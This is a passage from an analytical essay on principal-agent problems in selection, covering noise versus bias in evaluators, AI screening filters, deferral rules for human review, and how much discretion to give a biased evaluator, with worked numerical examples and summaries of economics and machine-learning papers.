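| Share who pass | 17% | 24% | 24% | 17% |
| Mean ability of those who pass | 2.91 | 1.83 | 2.51 | 2.12 |
| Chance of passing with an ability of 3 | 98% | 69% | over 99% | 55% |
| Chance of passing with an ability of 1 | 2% | 31% | 18% | 19% |

Shrinking the scores exactly swaps the two groups' shares of the places. It is better for the principal because it raises the mean ability of those selected from 2.27 to 2.35, but a member of group B then needs a score of 2.74, while a member of group A needs 1.46. Under both rules, a strong candidate from group B has a worse chance than an equally strong one from group A. This is easy to miss when the committee uses raw scores, because group B does well overall, with its weaker members getting places that its stronger members have lost through bad luck.

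In *Bayesian Injustice*, Dorst describes a selector who estimates everyone's qualifications as accurately as the evidence allows. Signals about one group, the "Presties", have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, compared with 10 for the other group, the "Normies". With ten places, the median class contains eight Presties. A Prestie whose true qualification level is 70% has a 73% chance of a place, while an equally qualified Normie has a 26% chance. Dorst calls this outcome seriously unfair, even though the selector makes no mistake and favors neither group.

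Noise is a different problem from a score that is systematically too low for one group. If both groups had an error of 0.5 but the test understated the ability of everyone in group B by one point, a committee with a cut-off of 2 would pass 7% of group B and 17% of group A. A principal who knew about the understatement could correct it just by adding the point back. The principal can't correct noise this way, because nobody knows which members of group B had bad luck.

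The remedy for noise is more information. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) studies groups that differ in their average and in how uncertain the predictions about them are. It proves that removing the unequal effect of uncertainty requires over-representing the group with the lower average among those accepted, making more accurate predictions about its members than about the other group's, or both. It proposes collecting more data about people in disadvantaged groups. A principal who pays for each review has no reason of her own to do this while candidates from group A are plentiful. After the extra reading, a candidate from group B would be at best as easy to judge as one from group A, and would have cost her more. Somebody else would have to pay for the information or require her to collect it.

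### Error rates as a sign of misalignment

So far the principal has known what her evaluator selects for, but often she doesn't, particularly when the principal is the public and the evaluator is a company or agency that keeps its scoring system secret. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats such decision-makers as imperfect agents of the public. One of its opening examples is a CV-screening algorithm developed by Amazon that systematically disadvantaged women. Decision-makers usually defend secrecy by arguing that applicants would game a published system or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these dangers can be real, but point out that secrecy defended on these grounds can also hide a system that benefits the decision-maker and harms the public.

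They propose to look for misalignment in a system's two kinds of error: rejecting people it should have accepted and accepting people it should have rejected. If one kind is much more common than the other, or if error rates differ greatly between social groups, the law should presume that the decision-maker has to disclose more, unless it can justify the pattern. A lender, for example, loses money on a bad loan but may lose little by refusing a good borrower, so it has a motive to build a system that refuses too many. Publishing error rates does little to help applicants game the system or competitors copy it, so it is a low-risk first check.

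The selection model supports making this presumption rebuttable, because the same patterns can appear without any misalignment. About 16% of each group are able, meaning that their ability is above 2. With the common cut-off of 2 and the errors from the table above, the committee rejects 13% of the able candidates in group A and 32% of those in group B. It accepts 3% of the other candidates in group A and 16% of those in group B. This committee is selecting for the same thing as a principal who cares only about ability, and the whole difference between the groups comes from noise. Demanding an explanation would still be useful, since the committee might have knowingly chosen a test that was unreliable for group B when a better one was available.

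A shortage of places can also make one kind of error much more common than the other. When 16% of candidates are able but there are places for only 7%, any evaluator has to reject more than half of the able ones. So if the committee raised its cut-off for group A to 3, rejecting 54% of the able candidates and accepting fewer than one in a thousand of the others, those rates wouldn't show that it cared only about avoiding bad admissions. The balance between the two kinds of error is better evidence of an evaluator's priorities where the number of acceptances is open, as with loans or eligibility for a benefit.

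Misalignment can also leave the error rates looking perfectly balanced. This can happen when a committee measures ability without error, ignores fit, and accepts exactly as many people as deserve a place by the principal's standard. Each undeserving person it accepts takes the place of a deserving one, so the two kinds of error are equal in number. If fit is distributed the same way in both groups, the error rates are also the same for both. This committee would reject Tomas, even though his score contained no error. An investigator would find many mistakes, evenly spread, when judging its decisions by the principal's standard, but none when judging them by true ability, the quality the committee was built to measure.

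## Letting the evaluator filter and the principal inspect

The director gains almost nothing by splitting the places between her own reading and the AI system. But she could also use the AI system as a *filter*, an evaluator that decides which candidates the principal inspects and leaves the final choice to her. The all-or-nothing result doesn't cover this arrangement, because it assumes that both methods draw on the same pool, while a filter gives the principal a better one.

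### What a filter is worth

Suppose one candidate in ten is good. Choosing a good candidate earns the principal 10, choosing a bad one loses her 2, and leaving the place empty earns her 0. A review costs 1 and always reveals whether a candidate is good. She has a free filter that passes 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the bad ones, and the pool never runs out.

If she reviews everyone, she needs ten reviews on average to find a good candidate, so her net utility is 10 − 10 = 0 per place. The filter passes 8 good and 18 bad candidates out of every 100, so 4 in 13 of those who pass are good. If she accepts everyone who passes without review, her net utility is (4 × 10 − 9 × 2)/13, or about 1.7 per place. If she reviews those who pass and takes only the good ones, she needs 3.25 reviews per place on average, so her net utility is 10 − 3.25 = 6.75.

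| Procedure | Review costs 0.1 | Review costs 1 | Review costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everyone | 9.0 | 0 | −20 |
| Accept the filter's picks unseen | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Filter, then review | 9.7 | 6.75 | 0.25 |

In a pool this large, filtering first is always better than reviewing everyone, because it saves 6.75 reviews per place. The principal should then review the filter's picks only if each review costs less than about 2.56. At a cost of 3, finding a good candidate among the picks costs 9.75, nearly all of the 10 he is worth, so she should accept the picks unseen.

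The director gains from filtering too. Suppose the AI system gives her the 150 highest-scoring applicants, and she reads their files and picks 50 fellows by combining her own reading with the score. The fellows then average 1.61 standard deviations above the pool. Reading three files per place lowers her utility by 0.15, so her net utility is 1.46, compared with 1.17 for the AI system alone and 0.92 for her own best search. The length of the shortlist matters little, since she would get 1.41 with 100 files and 1.45 with 200. A shortlist of 150 has a cut-off score of about 60, so she reads the files of Ines and Tomas, who both scored 62.

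A filter helps most when it contains information that the inspector lacks. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, model an algorithm that draws up a shortlist and a manager who hires from it. They prove that if the accuracy of each stays fixed, the average quality of hires falls as their scores become more correlated, up to a limit that depends on the two accuracies. In the director's case, raising the correlation between the AI system's score and her own reading from 0.45 to 0.70 would lower the fellows' average from 1.61 to 1.56. The effect is small here, but it is still a reason not to train a filter to imitate the person who will check its work.

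Parasurama and Ipeirotis also have data on nearly 800,000 applicants to eight American technology firms. A typical job attracted 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed the first screening and about 2 received offers. The correlation between screeners' and managers' assessments averaged 0.43, and was higher in finance (0.49) than in legal work and public relations (0.35). These correlations are indirect because the firms recorded only yes-or-no decisions. Parasurama and Ipeirotis trained one model to predict screeners' decisions from résumés and another to predict managers' decisions, and compared the two models' scores.

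### When wrongly rejected candidates matter

The filter in the worked case rejects a fifth of the good candidates, but this does not hurt the principal as long as there are always more candidates to look at. A filter that passed only 40% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones would serve her equally well, since 4 in 13 of the candidates it passed would still be good.

This changes in a small pool. Suppose there are 100 applicants, 10 of them good, and 10 places. The first filter passes 8 good applicants and 18 bad ones, so if reviewing each applicant costs 1, the principal gets 80 − 26 = 54. The stricter filter passes 4 good applicants and 9 bad ones, which gives her only 27. With only four places, she would fill them all from either shortlist.

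The good applicants that the filter rejects matter more when reviews cost less. At a review cost of 0.1, the first filter gives the principal 80 − 2.6 = 77.4, but she would get 100 − 10 = 90 by reading all the files. The filter rejects two good applicants, together worth 20, and reading the 74 rejected files to find them is worthwhile if a review costs less than 20/74, or about 0.27.

She can avoid this choice by using the filter to order the files instead of rejecting any. She reads the most promising first and continues as long as the next file is worth the effort of reading it. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audits a tool of this kind that a Dutch platform for academic vacancies uses. A hiring committee labels a few CVs as relevant or irrelevant, and the tool re-sorts the pile after each label.

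They tested it on 300 synthetic CVs, half of them relevant. A committee reading in the tool's order would find 95% of the relevant CVs after reading 49% of the pile, compared with 47.5% in a perfect order and 95% in an arbitrary one. When only a tenth of the CVs were relevant, as in the worked case, the committee would read 16%. That is much less than in an arbitrary order, but 1.63 times as much as in a perfect one, compared with 1.06 times when half were relevant.

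The audit also found that the language model that wrote the CVs had made the better ones longer, so sorting by length put all 75 of the best candidates on top. The main result held when Mohammadi and colleagues generated a new set of CVs with similar lengths. Another problem was the button that suggested which CV to label next. It originally picked the CVs the model was least sure about, a standard way to train a model with few labels. But somebody has to read each CV to label it, and most of the ones it picked were irrelevant. After 120 labels, the committee would have read 82% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant CVs, compared with 69% if it had labeled CVs at random and 65% if it had labeled none. No real applicants or committees took part in these tests, so they don't show whether a tired committee would keep reading long enough to reach the last good candidates.

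### An evaluator that chooses what to propose

A filter like the director's AI system makes mistakes that don't depend on what she will do next. A recruitment firm, by contrast, may examine ten candidates and put forward the one it likes best, and the principal never learns about the other nine. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, work out how much she can lose this way.

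In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's main model, the evaluator examines n candidates and proposes one. Each candidate has one value to the principal and another to the evaluator. The principal sees what the proposed candidate is worth to her and can accept or reject him, but she can't pay the evaluator more for a better proposal. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that no more complicated exchange would get her a better result than announcing in advance which candidates she will accept.

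A single threshold guarantees the principal at least half the expected value she would get by seeing all n candidates and picking her favorite. She sets the threshold, θ, at the median of the best candidate's value, so that there is an even chance that at least one of the n candidates clears it. The guarantee holds however far the evaluator's preferences are from hers, even if she doesn't know what they are. It requires that she know n and how candidates' values are distributed, and that no candidate be worth less to her than leaving the place empty.

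The proof is short. If xᵢ is the value of candidate i, the best candidate's value satisfies

E[best] ≤ θ + Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺]

where (xᵢ − θ)⁺ is the amount by which a candidate exceeds the threshold, or zero if he falls short. Half the time somebody clears θ, and the evaluator then proposes such a candidate because a rejected proposal gains him nothing. This gives the principal at least θ/2. She also gets whatever the proposed candidate is worth above θ. For each candidate, there is at least an even chance that none of the others clears the threshold, in which case the evaluator has to propose this one if he clears it. She therefore collects at least half of each term in the sum, and at least half of the right side altogether.

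In general, no rule can guarantee the principal more than half the best candidate's average value. Suppose nearly every candidate is worth 1 to her, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the group includes someone worth 1,000. The best candidate is worth about 2 on average. Suppose also that the evaluator prefers the ordinary candidates. If the principal accepts ordinary candidates, the evaluator will almost always propose one, and she gets 1. If she accepts only the exceptional candidate, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 1,000, which also averages 1.

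The median threshold protects her against cases like this, but it can be much too strict in ordinary ones. Suppose ten candidates have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the evaluator's preferences are unrelated to hers. The best candidate is worth 91 on average. The median rule sets the threshold at 93, which leaves the place empty half the time and gives her an average of 48. A threshold of 73 would give her an average of 83. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that when preferences are unrelated, a suitable threshold secures at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best candidate's value. If the principal can also see how much the evaluator likes the proposed candidate, she can set a higher threshold for candidates he likes more. With many candidates, this raises the guarantee to about 75%.

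### Paying to check the proposal

This guarantee depends on the principal seeing what the proposed candidate is worth. If checking costs money, an evaluator who expects her to skip it can exaggerate the candidate's value. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) study a model in which the evaluator can lie and the principal can either pay for each candidate she checks or accept one unchecked.

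Inspection alone can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose each of 100 candidates has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is worth 0 otherwise, and an inspection costs 0.02. That is twice a candidate's expected value of 0.01, so a principal working alone should pick one at random without inspecting any. If an evaluator knows which candidates are good, the principal can ask for a good one and inspect only that one. At least one candidate is good with probability 63%, so her expected payoff is at least 0.61 after subtracting the inspection cost.

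Delegating and then checking the proposal can fail just as badly. If each candidate is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 and an inspection costs 1, checking a proposal yields at most 0 after the inspection cost, while picking a candidate without inspecting anyone yields 0.5 on average.

A principal who can use either method does much better. She can ask the evaluator for one proposal and inspect it against a threshold, or take the candidate with the highest average value without inspecting him. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that if delegation itself is free, the better of these two options gives her at least a third of what the best possible procedure could. They first show that no procedure can guarantee more than the sum of two amounts: the highest average value of any candidate, and the expected value of the best candidate after paying to inspect him. Taking a candidate without inspection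 earns all of the first amount, and asking for a proposal earns at least half of the second, by the result of Kleinberg and Kleinberg. If the better option is worth M, the first amount is therefore at most M and the second at most 2M, so the best procedure is worth at most 3M.

The share rises to one half when all candidates cost the same to inspect. The best procedure then either accepts a candidate without inspection or pays the full inspection cost at least once, so it can earn at most the larger of the two amounts rather than their sum.

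With unequal costs, the rule can guarantee at most a third of what the best procedure earns. In the example that proves this, two candidates are free to inspect and each has a 1% chance of being worth 100, while a third is certainly worth 1 but costs 1 to inspect. The best procedure checks the first two and takes the third if neither is worth 100, which earns 2.97 on average. Under the rule, the principal takes the third candidate immediately and earns 1, because the rule values delegation only at its guaranteed half. If she calculated what delegation would earn in this case, she would delegate and earn 1.99 on average.

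These are shares of the most that any procedure could guarantee, which is far less than the best candidate's value when an inspection costs nearly that much. The guaranteed share falls if the evaluator charges a fee, from 33% to 31% when the fee is a tenth of the best candidate's value after inspection, and to 25% when it is a quarter. The fee hardly matters if the evaluator is an AI system that costs a few cents per file.

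The option to accept a candidate without inspection is worth much less here than in the worked case. The filter's picks were worth 1.7 uninspected in that case, because the filter made random errors but still favored good candidates. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that, when inspection costs are equal, for any procedure there is some evaluator whose uninspected proposals are worth no more to the principal than the candidate with the highest average value. An average candidate in the worked case is worth −0.8, so the principal would rather leave the place empty. Noise and misalignment are therefore no longer interchangeable, since a noisy filter can be useful without inspection but a strategic evaluator with unknown aims may not be.

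A principal who distrusts one evaluator can also ask several. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023), in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, give the example of a funder who chooses among proposals from competing researchers. If the researchers know what their rivals could offer, the one with the strongest idea has to submit something at least as good as the runner-up's best idea, or lose. The funder gets a proposal at least that good without knowing the distribution of idea quality. The protection is weak if one researcher is far ahead of the rest. It can also fail if the researchers don't know each other's ideas, and in some cases they all submit the proposals that are worst for the funder.

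### Sending only some cases to a person

In all these arrangements the principal makes or approves the final choice. She could also let the evaluator decide most cases and review only those where a mistake is likely or expensive. Computer scientists call this deferral, and the basic rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. A case should go to a person if

r × (cost of the error) > review cost + expected cost of the reviewer's own errors

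where r is the probability that the evaluator is wrong about this case. If there is time for only k reviews, they should go to the k cases where the left side exceeds the right by the most.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested such rules on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They assigned a loss of 100 to missing a dangerous day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. With a perfect reviewer, a day predicted to be safe should go to review if the chance of error is above 1%, and a day predicted to be dangerous should go if it is above 33%.

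In the worked case, wrongly rejecting a good candidate loses 10, so under the rule a rejected file deserves a review if it has more than a 10% chance of being good. The actual chance is 2 in 74, or 2.7%, so the principal should not review rejected files. Wrongly accepting a bad candidate loses 2, so a file that passed the filter deserves a review if it has more than a 50% chance of being bad. The actual chance is 69%, which makes reviewing the filter's picks worthwhile up to a review cost of about 1.4, compared with 2.56 in the earlier calculation. The rule considers each case alone, which suits a lender who can approve any number of loans. When places are limited, a bad candidate also takes a place that a good one could have had, so reviewing is worth more.

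Yu and colleagues compared ways of estimating r. The simplest method uses the model's stated confidence unadjusted. A more elaborate method trains a second model to predict the first one's errors from six kinds of signal. It was slightly better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for the simplest method, and had a higher total cost per day (0.567 compared with 0.416). Across 12 other prediction models, each of these two methods had the lower total cost for six.

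Review can also make decisions worse. It raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model *on the cases that go to review*. In the river study, the model was right on 93.05% of the days sent to review. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The model's accuracy on the reviewed days was this high because the rule sent many days to review on which the model was probably right but a miss would have been very harmful.

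A poor reviewer did badly on cost as well as accuracy. With a reviewer who was right 70% of the time, the total cost was 1.56 per day, even when the rule allowed for the reviewer's mistakes. A fully automatic rule that leaned toward predicting danger cost 0.596 per day. The simulated reviewers were equally reliable on easy and hard days, but a real reviewer may do worst on the cases that are also hard for the model. A principal should therefore measure her reviewers' accuracy on the cases they will receive.

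Deferring to the principal when confidence is low works well against noise but badly against misalignment. An AI system might flag Ines's file because a page of her transcript is hard to read, but there is no reason for it to flag Tomas's, because his score contains no error. A confidence rule can miss other systematic errors too. When Yu and colleagues applied their model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, but the confidence rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. A separate check for unfamiliar data prevented the errors, assuming a perfect reviewer, but only by sending every day at every station to a person.

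### Asking a person about part of a file

The director could deal with Tomas's problem by looking at every shortlisted file but judging only what the AI system can't. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, study this kind of division of work in peer review. They split the assessment of a paper into ten aspects, such as clarity, originality and the strength of its evidence. An AI system scores all ten, and a person gives an opinion on only a few.

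They choose the aspects by multiplying how much each one matters to the final judgment by how much of the human opinion on it remains unpredictable once the AI system's scores are known. In the director's case, academic strength and fit matter equally. The AI system's score leaves 36% of the variation in academic strength unexplained, but all of the variation in fit. Learning an applicant's fit is therefore almost three times as valuable as learning his exact academic strength.

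The rule doesn't send people to the aspects where they disagree most with the AI system. If the system rated the clarity of every paper two points too high but still ranked the papers as people would, a simple correction would fix its scores and nobody would need to check them. But if it gave every paper nearly the same score for originality, a human opinion would add a lot.

Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They used three inexpensive language models, now more than a year old. When asked for a decision, one model recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers the conference had rejected. Its scores for the ten aspects were more useful. A statistical model that used only those scores predicted the reviewers' average rating with a typical error of 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Human opinions on all ten aspects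 reduced the error to 0.48, and so did the AI scores combined with human opinions on just three (evidence, originality and significance). The results for the other two language models were similar. The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper, so a fixed list would have worked as well. With two aspects, choosing those with the most expected disagreement gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger.

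These results probably overstate how well the method works. A language model extracted the human opinions from old reviews; no reviewer answered questions about single aspects. The ratings to be predicted came from the same reviews. In a stricter test, Tan and colleagues took the opinions from one reviewer and predicted the ratings of the others. Three aspects then achieved between 89% and 95% of the improvement from using all ten, compared with 94% to 98% before. Both tests measure agreement with reviewers, who may be misaligned with what the conference wants.

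The rule can also miss important aspects that rarely come up. It never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that the conference decide in advance which aspects a person must always judge. In their data, this added one question per paper and barely changed the accuracy. They also recommend a full human review of some randomly chosen papers.

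They make no claim about how many hours the method would save, because a reviewer has to read most of a paper before answering even one question about it. Similarly, asking the director only about fit could save most of the hour she spends on each file if she can judge fit from a one-page summary, but would save very little if she has to read the whole proposal first.

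## How much discretion to give a biased evaluator

The director can judge fit only if she understands the applicant's field. Suppose some applicants are marine biologists, and she can't tell a promising one from a weak one. A colleague in the field can, but he would like the fellowship to fund more marine biology. She has to decide how much of the decision to leave to him.

### Bias, ignorance and the price of finding out

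The simplest version has one decision, how many places to give marine biology. Suppose the right number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, and the loss is the square of the error. Without any information, the director should choose 10, and her expected loss is the variance of the right number, 20²/12 or 33.3. The colleague knows the right number but always wants five more, so if he decides, her loss is 5² = 25. She could also study the field herself. Suppose this would leave a variance of 10 and take time equivalent to a loss of 8, for a total expected loss of 18.

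In general, she should let the evaluator decide if

b² < σ² and b² < p + v

where b is his bias, σ² is the variance of what she doesn't know, p is the price of her own signal and v is the variance that would remain after she bought it. If the evaluator's knowledge is imperfect, the variance of his remaining error is added to b². Noise and misalignment therefore still do the same kind of harm, as long as he has complete freedom.

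The director can do better by limiting her colleague's freedom. Economists call the set of decisions she allows a *delegation set*. Bengt Holmström introduced the problem of choosing one in 1977 and returned to it in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). In this example, the best set allows any number of places up to 15. This cap affects the colleague's choice only when the right number is above 10, when it averages 15. When the right number is below 10, he still takes five places too many. The director's expected loss falls to 16.7, lower than with full freedom or none, and slightly lower than if she studied the field.

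A cap reduces the harm from bias but not the harm from an unbiased evaluator's errors. Two evaluators who would do equal harm with full discretion can therefore differ in usefulness once the director sets limits.

The best delegation set in this example is an interval, with no gaps. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) recounts that Holmström proved this for evenly spread states, squared losses and a constant bias. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek later found a necessary and sufficient condition for an interval to be best when losses are squared, whatever the pattern of bias. Ball and Gao give a simpler test for a constant bias, which is that the probability density must not fall faster than a proportional rate of 1/b, here 20% per extra place.

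Adding a gap shows why. If the director forbade everything between 8 and 12, the colleague would take 8 when he wanted 9 and 12 when he wanted 11. If these cases were equally likely, the gap would make his choices less precise without changing their average. If low numbers were much more likely than high ones, it would mostly lower his choices, which would offset his bias.

### Asking for advice instead

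The director could also ask the colleague for the right number and make the decision herself. If he asked for 12 places, she would work out that the right number was 7. He would expect this and ask for more, so she couldn't rely on his number. Averaging many requests would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't help here because he chooses each request with her reaction in mind.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of advice shows how much the colleague can credibly tell her. If his bias were only 2, he could credibly say whether the right number was above or below 6, but nothing more precise. She would then choose 13 if he said above and 3 if he said below. When the right number is exactly 6, he wants 8, which is equally far from 3 and 13, so he has no reason to lie. With a bias of 5, he can't credibly tell her anything.

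| Procedure | Loss if bias is 2 | Loss if bias is 5 | Loss if bias is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide without information | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Ask for advice, then decide | 12.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Study the field, then decide | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Let the colleague decide | 4.0 | 25.0 | 49.0 |
| Let him decide up to the best cap | 3.5 | 16.7 | 26.1 |

Wouter Dessein compared delegation with advice in 2002 and found that a principal should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is small relative to her uncertainty. In this example, full delegation beats advice whenever the colleague's bias is small enough for his advice to contain any information. Advice does much worse because he distorts it in every case, while under delegation her only loss comes from his bias.

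Delegation has this advantage only if she keeps her promise not to overrule him. Once he has chosen 12, she knows the right number is 7 and would like to switch to it.

### The right to decide and actual control

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A principal with formal authority can always overrule the evaluator. But if she knows much less than he does and their aims are not too far apart, she approves his proposal for fear of picking something worse. He then has real authority without any formal right to decide. This happens most often when the principal has too many decisions to make and little time to learn about each one.

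In their model, the principal learns which option is best with probability E, and the evaluator does so with probability e. Each can raise this probability by working harder. Suppose the best option is worth 100 to her and the evaluator's favorite is worth 80 on average. If she keeps formal authority, her payoff before the cost of her own work is

100E + 80(1 − E)e

The evaluator's work matters only when the principal is uninformed, so he does less of it as E rises. If e equals 1 − E, for example, a principal who never investigates gets 80, while one who is informed half the time gets only 70. She has to be informed more than three quarters of the time before her investigations make up for the work he no longer does.

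The principal may therefore want to promise not to investigate, but the evaluator has little reason to believe her while she can still overrule him. Giving him formal authority makes the promise credible. Aghion and Tirole find that this encourages the evaluator's initiative but reduces the principal's control. Urgent decisions, divided ownership and a reputation for not interfering in small matters have a similar effect even when she keeps formal authority.

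This argument assumes that the evaluator works less when he expects to be overruled. Overruling an AI system does not reduce its effort if it scores every file the same way whatever happens to its recommendations. But a director who approves the system's list of 50 without time to read the files has still given it real authority.

### Limits for a biased interviewer

A principal selecting applicants can limit the evaluator's discretion by using information they both see. Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, studies a firm that will hire a fixed share of its applicants. The firm and its hiring manager both see hard information, such as a test score. Only the manager sees soft information, such as how an interview went, and he also likes or dislikes each applicant for reasons unrelated to quality. The firm wants to maximize the average quality of its hires, while the manager wants to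 maximize the average of quality plus his bias.

Frankel shows that the firm should usually set an acceptance rate for each score and let the manager pick his favorites among the applicants with that score, rather than let him choose freely or ignore him and hire the top scorers. At the best rates, the least promising person accepted is equally good, on average, at every score. If everything follows a normal distribution, the best rates form an S-shaped curve, close to zero at low scores and close to 100% at high ones. The firm can get the same result by letting the manager pick anyone he likes, as long as the average score of his picks is high enough.

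The fellowship's AI score could serve as the hard information. Suppose an interviewer meets the applicants and learns half of what the score leaves unexplained about their value. The director will accept 5% of applicants. If she took the top scorers, their value would average 1.17 standard deviations above the pool, and their scores would average 70.6. The next table compares that average value with what the interviewer can add, with the spread of his personal bias given in standard deviations of value.

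| Spread of the interviewer's bias | Mean quality if he chooses freely | Mean quality with the best limits | Lowest average score to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 64.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 66.2 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.31 | 68.3 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.21 | 69.8 |

With a bias of 1, letting the interviewer choose freely is worse than ignoring him, but the right limits make him useful. If he chose freely, the people he accepted would have an average score of 59.1. The best limits let him accept about 5% of applicants who score 60, 25% at 65, 61% at 70 and 89% at 75. He could accept about one in ten of those who score 62, as Ines and Tomas did, so he could still accept either of them.

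Frankel proves that an interviewer should have less discretion when he is more biased and more when he is better informed. To the director, his personal bias works like noise in his judgment. With the best limits on his discretion, the well-informed interviewer with a bias of 1 is exactly as useful to her as an unbiased one who learns only 13% of what the score leaves unexplained. Without limits, the unbiased interviewer still gives her 1.31, but the biased one gives her only 1.06. This is because the unbiased interviewer knows that his information is poor and relies more on the score, while the biased one has strong favorites and relies on it less.

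A systematic bias is easier to handle. Suppose the score measures only academic strength, the interview reveals only fit, and the interviewer gives fit three times the weight that the director does. They still agree on how to rank applicants with the same score. If the director knows how his weights differ from hers and how much he learns, she can set an acceptance rate at each score that selects the people she would have chosen with his information. An interviewer who cared too little about fit would follow the score too closely, so he would need a ceiling on the average score of the applicants he accepts rather than a floor.

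These results assume a very large pool. With fewer applicants, the firm can group scores into bands and set an acceptance rate for each, such as none of the lowest quarter of the scale, 10% of the next, 25% of the third and 50% of the top. Frankel tested both these band limits and a required average score on pools of 12 to 96 applicants, with a third accepted. Both kept most of the benefit, but the required average did better because a manager who meets several unusually good low scorers can accept them all if he balances them with high scorers. Under certain conditions, a minimum average is also the best rule when the firm doesn't know how biased or well informed the manager is.

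The right limit can depend on the direction of the bias. Malladi (2021), in *Delegated Costly Screening*, considers an official who screens applicants by making them do something burdensome, such as menial work in return for welfare payments. If he cares more than the policymaker does about avoiding wrong awards, she can set a floor at the smallest award she would make herself. His best choice is then the scheme she wants, and she needs to know only the direction of his bias. If he cares more than she does about sparing applicants the burden, this floor has no effect, and any rule that helps depends on the details of his preferences. These results assume that both judge a scheme by its worst case.

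When hiring is repeated, the principal can also adjust the evaluator's discretion over time. In *The Dean and The Chair* (Martellini and Menzio, 2023), a department chair assesses candidates from a group he is biased against, whom the dean can't assess herself. Under the dean's best policy, the chair's prospects of keeping control improve each time he hires someone from the group and worsen each time he doesn't. After enough refusals, the dean may take over for good and hire every candidate from the group. This does better than full delegation, direct control or a yearly quota, because the chair accepts some candidates he would otherwise refuse. The policy works only if the evaluator cares about keeping his influence.

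### When bias helps and knowledge hurts

If the evaluator already has the information he needs, a smaller bias is always better for the principal. Ball and Gao show that a larger bias can be better when the evaluator has to do research that takes effort and may fail. They assume that the principal can't see how hard the evaluator works but can forbid certain decisions, including ones in the middle of the range.

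Suppose the colleague initially knows as little as the director about how many marine biologists deserve a place, and has no bias. If his research fails, he will choose 10, which is also her best guess. She could make failure more unpleasant for him by forbidding everything between 9 and 11, but he would then choose 9 or 11, which hurts her as much as him. If he has a bias of 1, his best guess is 11. She can forbid everything between 10 and 12, and when his research fails he can settle for 10, the number she wants. The ban gives him a reason to work and hurts her only when his research succeeds and the number he would then prefer is forbidden. Ball and Gao prove that a small bias is better for her than none for a range of levels of research effort, though not for all.

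Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) find in *Optimally Biased Expertise* that a director can benefit from an evaluator whose initial beliefs differ from hers. Suppose she thinks an applicant is 90% likely to be unsuitable, and a right decision is worth 1 both to her and to the evaluator. An evaluator who agrees with her expects to gain only 0.1 by finding out the truth, while one who thinks the chances are even expects to gain 0.5. If finding out costs the evaluator 0.2, only the second will investigate, so the director prefers him.

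In the full model, the evaluator can also choose what kind of evidence to look for, and one whose opinion differs too much from the principal's looks for evidence that serves his own view. The best choice is an evaluator who leans the same way as the principal, but less strongly. This result assumes that the evaluator bears the burden of learning himself. If the director pays for an AI system's computing time and decides how thoroughly it examines each file, she doesn't need a difference of opinion to make it work harder.

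More knowledge can also make a biased evaluator worse. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies a principal who sees an algorithm's prediction and can either act on it or pass the case to a person with private information. Suppose the director gains 6 from accepting a good applicant and loses 4 from accepting a bad one, so she wants to accept anyone with more than a 40% chance of being good. The evaluator wants to accept only those with at least a 60% chance. The algorithm gives an applicant a 70% chance.

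| What the evaluator's information can show | His decisions | Director's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 65% or 75% | Accepts in both cases | 3.0 |
| 50% or 90% | Rejects at 50%, accepts at 90% | 2.5 |
| 30% or 90% | Rejects at 30%, accepts at 90% | 3.3 |

Acting on the prediction would give the principal 3.0. The moderately informed evaluator does worse because he learns enough to reject applicants at 50%, whom she would have accepted. Xu proves that passing a case to the evaluator is strictly better only if his information could lead to either decision and the principal would agree with whichever he made if she knew what he knows.

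The harm disappears if the principal may decline to delegate, because she can then act on the prediction herself. Xu therefore warns that requiring a person in every case can make decisions worse, citing the European Union's requirement of human oversight for high-risk AI systems. That requirement matches the model only if oversight means that a person makes the final decision in every case. An overseer who can stop the system but usually lets its decisions stand is more like a principal who may decline to delegate.

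### Trusting an evaluator with one kind of decision or with all

The director can accept a colleague with a bias of 2 because his mistakes would do less harm than her own ignorance, but she might still refuse to let him run the fellowship. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes universal delegation, in which the principal would hand over any decision, from context-specific delegation, in which she hands over only decisions of a particular kind.

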